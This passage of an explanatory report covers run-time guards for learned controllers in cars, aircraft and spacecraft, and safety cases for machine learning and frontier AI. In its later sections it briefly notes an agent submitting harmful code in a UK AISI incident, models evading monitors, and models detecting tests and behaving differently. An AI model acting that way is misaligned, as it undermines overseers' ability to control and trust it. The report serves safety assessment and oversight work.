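The guard applies the allowed command closest to the learned controller's output. It changes nothing beyond 68 m and brakes fully at 40 m. The vehicle slows down earlier than under Simplex, but more smoothly.

Engineers can use a different kind of guard when they already have the right answer for every case. Christensen, Stefani and colleagues (2026), in *On the Applicability of Safety Nets*, trained networks to reproduce tables of collision-avoidance advice from simplified systems related to ACAS Xu. They compared each network with every entry in the original table and stored the entries it got wrong in a much smaller table. At runtime, the system checks the small table first and runs the network only if it finds no entry there.

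The best networks reproduced at least 97% of the data. With the corrections added, the system matched the original table at every point, and for horizontal manoeuvres it took up almost a thousand times less space. But the check covers only the points listed in the table, not the situations between them. The system would also repeat any bad advice in the original table.

### Trials on aircraft and drones

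*Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (Singletary, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) reports flight tests from September 2024 of a guard based on barrier functions on the X-62 VISTA, a modified F-16. The guard blends the pilot's commands with those of a backup manoeuvre, a level 180-degree turn, and gives the backup more weight as the aircraft nears a limit. The guard completed all 14 planned tests over five flights, including some in which the pilot deliberately tried to exceed the limits.

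In the altitude test, the aircraft stayed between a floor of 18,700 feet and a ceiling of 22,700 feet, and in the other tests it did not enter the forbidden airspace. It exceeded its g-force limit by fractions of a g. The guard's commands had stayed within the limit, but its model of how the aircraft responds to commands was too simple. Singletary and colleagues suggest a larger margin or a better model.

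Even if the fourteen successful tests had been independent samples of normal use, the zero-failure formula would allow a failure rate of up to 19%. The case for the guard therefore rests mainly on its mathematics and on how well the model fits the aircraft. The trial also tested the guard on a human pilot rather than a learned controller. Learned controllers have flown the same aircraft in practice dogfights, coming within 2,000 feet of a crewed F-16 at 1,200 miles an hour, according to the Air Force Research Laboratory's *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning*.

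Dunlap, Hamilton and colleagues (2024) guarded a learned controller in *Demonstrating Reinforcement Learning and Run Time Assurance for Spacecraft Inspection*. They trained a network to fly a simulated spacecraft around another and inspect 99 points on the second one's surface, and had a small drone copy the motion in a laboratory. They trained the network without the safety limits. In one run, the guard often intervened to enforce speed limits, and the network did not inspect every point.

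The team also tested the guard with a conventional controller that steered straight for the other spacecraft. In simulation, the guard kept the two 10 m apart. When the guard received the drone's measured position instead, the simulated spacecraft and the drone both crossed the 10 m limit, then settled close to it. The guard prevented a collision but failed to maintain the required distance. Dunlap and colleagues suggest using barrier functions that allow for disturbances.

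*Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network* (2022) describes plans for an earlier flight test in which a neural network would fly one aircraft in formation with another. Run-time assurance was to prevent collisions, and a human safety pilot would be ready to take control at any time.

### Detecting unfamiliar inputs

A monitor that works from camera images needs a way to check when those images are reliable. The National Academies describe two kinds of detector for this. An operational-domain detector checks whether the system is in conditions it was built for. For example, a car allowed to drive itself only on motorways in daylight and good weather could use satellite positioning to identify the road and a camera to check for darkness and fog. A novelty detector looks for unfamiliar objects within the intended conditions, such as a new kind of vehicle.

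Novelty detectors are hard to train and test, because once engineers have collected examples of something new, they usually want to train the main component on them. They can instead leave some known objects, such as tractors, out of the training data and measure how often the detector flags them, although new objects that appear later may not resemble the ones left out.

Engineers also have to decide how sensitive the detector should be. Suppose one image in 1,000 contains something unfamiliar, and a detector flags 95% of those images and 1% of the rest. In 100,000 images, it raises 95 correct alarms and 999 false ones, and misses five unfamiliar objects. At ten images a second, that is a false alarm about every ten seconds. A car that stopped for every alarm would be useless and might cause accidents.

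False alarms matter less when the response is milder. The National Academies suggest that a car which cannot identify an object 100 m ahead should slow down and move closer, since it may then recognise the object. At night it could also turn up its headlights. If the object is unfamiliar and looks able to move, the car should give it plenty of room.

### What a guard depends on

Run-time assurance needs a known safe state, reliable information about the current situation, and a backup that works from wherever the learned controller has taken the system. It must also make few needless interventions.

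A car can usually stop in a safe place, a fixed-wing aircraft can circle at a safe height, and a spacecraft can coast in a safe orbit. These states are easy to describe with a few numbers, and engineers can use the laws of motion to predict whether the backup will reach them.

A guard can be dangerous if it acts on incorrect data. If a navigation fault gave Auto GCAS the wrong orientation for the aircraft, the system could roll the aircraft upside down and pull it into the ground. Auto GCAS therefore checks its inputs and does not act if a part it relies on has failed. Newer designs, such as the one in *Synergistic Simplex* (2026), apply run-time assurance to perception as well as to control.

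A backup that works against one hazard may fail when two arise at once. An aircraft may have one guard that prevents it from hitting the ground and another that keeps it out of forbidden airspace. If both dangers arise together, one experimental design deals with the most critical first, so the aircraft may enter forbidden airspace to avoid a crash. A single guard designed for both hazards might find a manoeuvre that avoids both, but it would cost more to develop.

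The developers of Auto GCAS were so concerned about needless interventions that they ranked preventing collisions third among its requirements, after doing no harm and not interfering with the pilot. One pilot said that pilots would probably switch the system off if a false alarm pulled the aircraft up even once. In a 1995 study, pilots flew towards the ground and pulled up when they felt they had to. Based on the results, the developers decided that the system should act only when less than 1.5 seconds remained before it was too late for the manoeuvre to work.

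That limit left enough time in May 2016, when a student pilot passed out in a turn at nearly 9 g and his F-16 went into a dive. Auto GCAS recovered the aircraft less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

### Agents that act through software

These conditions often fail for a general-purpose agent that writes code, sends messages and changes records. A dive towards the ground is dangerous regardless of who is flying or why, but a command that deletes a folder may be routine tidying or may destroy a company's only copy of its accounts. In the UK AISI incident in July 2026, submitting code to a software project was an ordinary action, and the harm lay in what the code would do.

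A monitor would have to interpret such actions to recognise the dangerous ones. No formula can do that, so the monitor would probably be another learned component. Safety would then depend on a learned part, which removes the main advantage of Simplex. The problem of the missing test oracle would also return, because a capable agent might write code whose faults the monitor could not find.

Knowing when to intervene is also harder with an agent than with a vehicle. The vehicle's monitor can calculate how soon the vehicle will reach the 43 m distance at which danger begins. But a message containing someone's medical records does all its harm when it is sent, and each earlier step, such as opening the file, may have been part of the agent's job. A monitor that blocked every action that could turn out badly would block much of the agent's useful work.

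Stopping an agent may not be safe either. An agent stopped halfway through moving a hospital's prescriptions to a new database could leave some patients' records incomplete in both the old database and the new one. Engineers can sometimes design the task so that unfinished changes are reversed, but they cannot reverse what a doctor did after reading an incomplete record.

Guards remain useful where an agent acts through something they can measure. If an agent sets the temperature of an industrial furnace, a separate thermostat can cut off the fuel at a fixed limit, however capable the agent is, but it can't detect whether the agent has ordered the wrong alloy.

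## Building and judging an assurance case

An assurance case is a written argument that a system is acceptable for a stated use. It draws together proofs, tests and guards, each of which supports only part of that conclusion. When the conclusion is about safety, the argument is called a safety case. According to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026), Britain's nuclear industry formally adopted safety cases in 1965, and industries from car making to healthcare have since followed.

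*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes three basic parts of a safety case. A claim is a statement that is either true or false. Evidence, such as a set of test results, establishes facts. An argument explains why the evidence supports the claim. Most cases also list assumptions, which are accepted without proof.

An assurance case might claim that a furnace never exceeds 900°C. The evidence is 500 tests in which a thermostat cut off the fuel at 880°C. The argument is that the heat remaining after the cut-off can raise the temperature by at most 10 degrees. One assumption is that the sensor sits in the hottest part of the furnace. If someone moves the sensor, the test results are still accurate but no longer support the claim.

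### AMLAS, stage by stage

Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS) is a method from the University of York for building a safety case while a team develops a learned component. *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) explains its six stages using a self-driving car's stop-sign detector.

In the scoping stage, the engineers work out what the car needs from the component, whatever technology they use to build it. Missing a stop sign could cause a collision, and so could braking for one that isn't there. After considering the car's speed, its braking and the camera's frame rate, the engineers set three requirements. The detector must find a stop sign on the car's path in 95% of frames when the sign is within 80 metres. It must report a non-existent sign in fewer than 1% of frames, and it must place each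 sign within 1.2 metres of its true position.

The team should apply the 95% in the first requirement to each sign separately. At 20 m/s, the car covers 80 metres in four seconds, so a camera that takes ten frames a second gives the detector 40 chances to find each sign. A detector that misses 5% of frames at random will find practically every sign. But if testers pool the frames from all signs, a detector that misses one sign in 20 in every frame can also score 95%.

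In the requirements stage, engineers turn these needs into measures that developers can use in training. In the example, the detector must reach a mean average precision of at least 0.90 in rain, fog, glare and darkness, and when signs are damaged or partly hidden. This score, from 0 to 1, combines missed signs, false detections and position errors. The engineers must also justify the threshold, which is difficult because good results on one kind of error can hide bad results on another.

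The data stage checks that the images are relevant, accurately labelled, balanced and complete. The images in the example came from Germany, so the team had to remove signs that British roads do not use. The listed conditions allow up to 1,728 combinations of rain, fog, glare, light, obstruction and damage. The team had too few images of heavy rain, so it added synthetic ones. It also reserved a set of verification images, which must stay independent of the model's development.

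During the learning stage, developers log their choices and the reasons for them. The example team saves computing time by starting from a network trained for a self-driving truck, so it must argue that the two vehicles encounter similar scenes. Several of the resulting models meet the requirements, and the team chooses the one with the best balance between missed signs and false detections.

The verification stage uses the reserved images, which deliberately include many hard cases, such as a partly hidden sign in fog and low light, so the raw error rate on them is not an estimate of the error rate in use. For fog, the engineers find the density at which the score falls below 0.90 and compare it with the densities they expect on the road.

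Finally, the deployment stage covers the move to the car. The car's computer stores the weights at lower precision, so the engineers repeat the verification tests on that hardware. They also list the assumptions that someone must monitor in service. At this stage, the team developing a prostate cancer system with AMLAS discovered a hazard that the original analysis had missed, in which the system correctly detected cancer but marked too little of the affected tissue.

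AMLAS makes gaps in an argument easier to find, but following it does not guarantee a good argument. Paterson and colleagues say that nobody has settled how to define precise safety measures for learned components. They designed the method mainly for supervised learning, in which a network learns from labelled examples, not for large language models.

### A small case for a taxiing camera

*Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems* (2023) describes Boeing's experimental TaxiNet, a network that takes a picture of a taxiway and estimates the aircraft's distance from the centre line and its heading error. A conventional controller then steers the aircraft. Asaadi, Denney and Pai studied a system of this kind for an uncrewed aircraft in *Quantifying Assurance in Learning-enabled Systems* (2020). Their main claim was that the aircraft stays within 2 metres of the centre line.

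A simplified case for this claim could combine a proof, test statistics and a monitor. The proof would show that the aircraft stays within 2 metres if the network's estimate of its position is never wrong by more than 1.5 metres. Suppose that each steering step removes half of the estimated distance from the centre line, and that wind moves the aircraft by up to 0.25 metres per step. If the aircraft starts a step within 2 metres, its distance after the step is at most:

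0.5 × 2 + 0.5 × 1.5 + 0.25 = 2 metres

The same calculation applies to every later step, so the aircraft never leaves the 2-metre band. As with the braking calculation for a guarded vehicle, this calculation does not depend on the size of the network. *Formal Verification and Run-time Monitoring for Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems* (Pasareanu, 2024) describes a more general method, in which software works out the conditions the network's outputs must satisfy for the whole system to be safe.

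Testing would then have to show that errors above 1.5 metres are rare. If 3,000 independent taxi runs contain no such error, the engineers can be 95% confident that such errors occur in fewer than one run in 1,000. This holds only if the runs match the light, weather and runways that the aircraft will encounter.

The monitor would handle the remaining errors by stopping the aircraft before it leaves the runway. Asaadi and colleagues' monitor estimates the probability that the aircraft is more than 2 metres off centre, and treats the claim as false when that probability reaches 30%. It predicts about two seconds ahead, a period based on how long the aircraft would take to run off the side after crossing the 2-metre limit. If the monitor catches 99% of violations, the combined failure rate appears to be one in 100,000 runs.

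That last figure is the weakest part of the case, because it assumes that the monitor works equally well whether or not the network has failed. Asaadi and colleagues tested networks and monitors in simulated conditions that neither had encountered. Under an overcast midday sky, one network detected only 1% of the moments when the aircraft was over the limit. The monitor detected 99%, but raised false alarms in 20% of the moments when the aircraft was within the limit. In clear weather at 11:45, the network detected 20% of the violations and the monitor 80%. With a monitor that misses one violation in five, the combined rate in this example would be one in 5,000.

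The monitor also uses images from the same camera, and part of it was trained on about 37,000 simulated examples. A dirty lens could therefore mislead both the network and the monitor. Collins Aerospace's *Run Time Assurance Architecture for Learning Enabled Systems* (2020) addresses this by adding monitors that use GPS and inertial sensors. Its design generates the switching logic from a formal specification, with a proof that the logic is correct, but the proof does not rule out a wrong GPS position.

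| Sub-claim | Support | Most doubtful assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Small estimation errors keep the aircraft within 2 m | Proof | Wind and steering behave as they do in the model |
| Large estimation errors are rare | Test statistics | The test runs resemble real taxiing |
| The aircraft stops in time after a large error | Monitor, with tests and a proof of its switching logic | The monitor and the network do not fail together |

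Engineers cannot fill gaps in such a case with results from similar systems. The version of TaxiNet in *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems* (2023) has 24 layers, while Asaadi and colleagues' network has about 100. The limits also differ. Boeing's requirement in *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System* (2020) was 1.5 metres, while *SAVER* (2024) used 1 metre and added noise to the camera images. In *SAVER*'s simulation, the aircraft started 5 metres off centre and had 100 metres to correct its position, but the system could not reach a 90% probability of bringing it within the limit.

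### What standards and regulators require

In aviation, much of the guidance on learned components is still in draft. EASA proposed its first specifications for trustworthy AI on 10 November 2025 (EASA, 2026). Public comments closed in March 2026, and AVweb reports that a second proposal will apply the general framework to individual areas of aviation. EASA released its newest guidance, which adds reinforcement learning, on 3 June 2026 and accepted comments until 12 August.

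The existing guidance, from March 2024, calls for a measurable limit on how much worse a network may perform on new data, and for evidence that moving the network to the aircraft's computer does not degrade it. The FAA also prefers measurements of the network's precision, its behaviour outside the operational domain, and whether the data cover all valid inputs. In the meantime, according to Bezzecchi and colleagues, both agencies handle early applications through project-specific agreements.

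The international standard that both could adopt is late. SAE International and the European standards body EUROCAE formed a joint committee in 2019 to write it as ARP6983 and ED-324. In August 2025, their *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025) gave a target of June 2026. EUROCAE's *WG-114* now lists the standard as a draft due on 31 December 2026, and a companion report on reinforcement learning as due in mid-2027. EASA had worried that the standard might arrive too late to support its rules, and the delay makes that concern more serious.

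Road-vehicle standards are more developed. UL 4600, a US standard for autonomous products, first appeared in April 2020 and reached its third edition in March 2023. It calls for a safety case and lists the topics the case must address, but leaves the choice of technology and test methods to the manufacturer. ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, covers AI in road vehicles and calls for an argument that the AI part is safe enough for its role. It is a "publicly available specification", which ISO can issue faster than a full international standard. Neither document is law, so manufacturers have to follow them only where a regulator or customer requires it.

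### Safety cases for general models

The stop-sign and taxiing cases start from a known task, but developers of general models often discover what a model can do only after training it. Lee and colleagues add that when a company builds a product on someone else's model, the supplier may update the model without notice and invalidate the company's case.

*Safety Cases: How to Justify the Safety of Advanced AI Systems* (Joshua Clymer and colleagues, 2024) proposes ways to argue that such a model is safe. An inability argument is that the model could not cause a catastrophe even if someone wanted it to. An argument from safeguards is that even if the model might be able to cause a catastrophe, filters, monitoring or restricted access would prevent it. An argument from behaviour is that the model would not cause serious harm even where it could.

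Each of these arguments needs different evidence. Evaluators test the limits of the model's skill to support an inability argument, and try to defeat the safeguards to support a safeguards argument. If 1,000 people a year would try to misuse a model and the safeguards stop 99% of them, ten would still succeed, so the developer also has to show how much damage ten people could do. The UK AI Security Institute has sketched a safeguards argument for cases where the threat is the model itself. It assumes that the model may try to evade its monitors.

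An assurance case is hardest to base on the model's behaviour, because the model may detect that it is being tested and behave differently. Developers would need other evidence of how the model makes its choices, but current methods for examining a network's internals are too unreliable to support the whole argument on their own.

### The cyber inability template

Arthur Goemans and colleagues published a detailed inability argument in 2024, called *Safety Case Template for Frontier AI: A Cyber Inability Argument*. It concludes that a model does not pose an unacceptable risk of cyberattacks. In simplified form, the premises are:

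1. The developer has identified the ways in which the model could lead to serious harm, such as by helping a novice attack critical infrastructure.
2. For each of these, the developer has chosen proxy tasks that a model capable of causing the harm would be able to complete.
3. The evaluation brings out the model's full ability on those tasks.
4. The model fails the tasks.

The first premise requires the developer to think of every route to harm, and they may miss some. Feakins and colleagues found a related weakness in the template. The template provides evidence for the claim that the model poses no risk of a novel cyberattack, but no argument for why that evidence is enough. A reader therefore has to guess how tests of known attacks could rule out unknown ones.

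The second premise requires the proxy tasks to be no harder than the real attack. For instance, a model that fails a task when working alone may still be very useful to a person who can do the missing step. The third premise depends on good elicitation.

Even the fourth premise is less secure than it sounds. If a model fails all 20 independent attempts at a task, its true success rate could still be as high as 14%, by the formula for a clean test record. At that rate, an attacker who made 20 attempts against the model would have a 95% chance of succeeding at least once.

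Suppose the next version completes 5 of the 20 attempts. The fourth premise is then false, and the argument fails. The model may still be unable to carry out a real attack, because the proxy tasks may be easier than a real attack, but the case no longer gives any reason to believe that it is unable. The developer could choose harder proxy tasks, which would be reasonable if a new analysis showed that the old ones were far too easy, but it would also be a convenient way to keep the old conclusion.

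A developer that cannot argue from inability has to argue from safeguards, which requires new evidence about how well the filters work, how quickly staff respond to misuse, and whether thieves could copy the weights. An inability argument works only while the model is weak, so the developer needs to prepare the safeguards argument before the model starts passing the capability tests. Some models have already reached that point in hacking. Claude Mythos 5, the model in the UK AISI incident, is a poor candidate for an argument from total inability.

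### What laboratories and governments have adopted

Feakins and colleagues report that Anthropic and Google DeepMind include safety cases in their safety frameworks, and that the UK AI Security Institute made them a research priority in 2024. These choices are voluntary, and a company that writes its own safety case also decides whether it is good enough.

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, signed on 29 September 2026, promises some outside checks. President Trump signed it with executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. National Law Review's *Trump's AI Accord* describes four layers:

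- controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and use
- an internal team that checks whether those controls work and problems get fixed
- an independent external auditor or evaluator who assesses the controls
- an independent committee of the company's board, which oversees the reports

The accord has no legal force or penalties. It does not name the auditors or define what they must test, and Kumari, in *US AI accord*, notes that it sets no single testing method. Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026) that the companies had agreed to form their internal teams and hire auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, so the companies are to choose their auditors a month before they know the standards. A federal task force is also due to report on AI's risks and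 opportunities around the beginning of February, going by the dates in Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026).

An audit of controls also covers less than a safety case. An auditor might confirm that a company runs its hacking tests on every model and sends the results to the board. If the tests are too easy to defeat or leave out an important kind of attack, the company could pass the audit with a dangerous model. To prevent this, the standards would have to let auditors judge both the tests and the company's reasons for accepting the remaining risk.

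### Criticisms and replies

In 2011 Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, warned that safety cases encourage confirmation bias. People who set out to show that a system is safe tend to notice supporting evidence and overlook the rest. She argued that engineers should instead try to show how the system could be unsafe.

Supporters reply that a good method includes this kind of challenge. AMLAS, for example, calls for verifiers who are independent of the developers and gather test data with an "adversarial mindset". This improves the tests, but the developer still chooses the claim and writes the argument. An independent reviewer who can order new tests offers stronger protection than one who only reads the finished document.

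The Nimrod disaster shows what can happen without such a challenge. In September 2006 a British Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan after refuelling in the air, and all 14 people on board died. The aircraft had a recent safety case, but Charles Haddon-Cave's official review in 2009 found that it left about 40% of the hazards "open" and another 30% "unclassified". Many of those involved assumed the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for 30 years, and treated the case as paperwork. Defenders of safety cases blame how people did the work rather than the method. That is a fair reading of the Nimrod case, but a method that people can easily reduce to paperwork needs reviewers with the power to reject the result.

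Haddon-Cave proposed replacing safety cases with "risk cases". Clymer and colleagues instead suggested that developers of advanced AI have a risk case reviewed alongside the safety case. Feakins and colleagues object that Britain's Ministry of Defence considered risk cases and rejected them. Giving someone the time and access to argue against deployment would directly address Leveson's concern, whatever the document is called.

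Numbers can also make a case look stronger than it is. Suppose a claim depends on ten assumptions, and the case's authors are 95% sure of each. If the assumptions are independent, the chance that all ten are true is about 60%. If they are all true or all false together, it is 95%. The authors rarely have data to choose between these figures. In 2017, Patrick Graydon and Michael Holloway of NASA examined published methods for calculating confidence in an argument and found that the methods could give implausible results.

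Asaadi and colleagues avoid part of this problem by calculating confidence from the system's behaviour and comparing the results with the aircraft's true position in simulation. In one scenario, they calculated about 95% confidence that the aircraft was within 2 metres of the centre line. That figure applies to the aircraft's position at one moment, not to the safety of the whole system. The 30% threshold for acting on a violation came from engineering judgement.

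Feakins and colleagues' main criticism is that safety cases for frontier AI begin too late. Aircraft makers argue that an engine is safe partly because of decisions they made throughout its design. Frontier AI developers usually finish a model before looking for dangerous behaviour, then argue that it is safe to release because they found none. Feakins and colleagues warn that this could lead to "paper safety", in which the safety case only confirms a decision already made.

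Nobody knows how to design a language model to have exactly the abilities its makers want, but developers still make choices that affect the risk. They can remove material on biological weapons from the training data, for example, or avoid designs that hide the model's reasoning. An assurance case started before training can record the hazards behind those choices and let a reviewer ask why the developer rejected safer options. It would not solve the problem of judging answers beyond the evaluators' own ability.

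The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt worries instead that writing safety cases harms how developers reason about risk. He thinks they should concentrate on gathering evidence. Feakins and colleagues answer that a proper safety case is a way of collecting evidence about risk throughout development. Both views count against a polished argument written just before release.

### Questions for a reviewer

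Some of these questions are adapted from ones that EASA suggests regulators ask about AI in aviation. The others follow from the failures and disputes above.

- Which version of the system does the claim cover, for which use, and what should nobody use it for?
- How could all the evidence be accurate and the claim still be false?
- Does each piece of evidence come from this system, with the same limits and operating conditions as the claim?
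- Which assumption would do the most damage if it were wrong, and who will notice if it stops being true?
- Could one cause, such as a dirty lens or a shared training set, defeat two protections at once?
- Who tried to show that the system was unsafe, what access did they have, and which of their findings remain unresolved?
- What tests did the developer run but leave out of the case?
- If the case gives a confidence figure, what observation would show that the figure was wrong?
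- Which gain in capability would overturn the argument, and are the safeguards that would then be necessary already working?
- Did the case change any decision about the design or release, and who has the authority to stop the release if the answers are not good enough?
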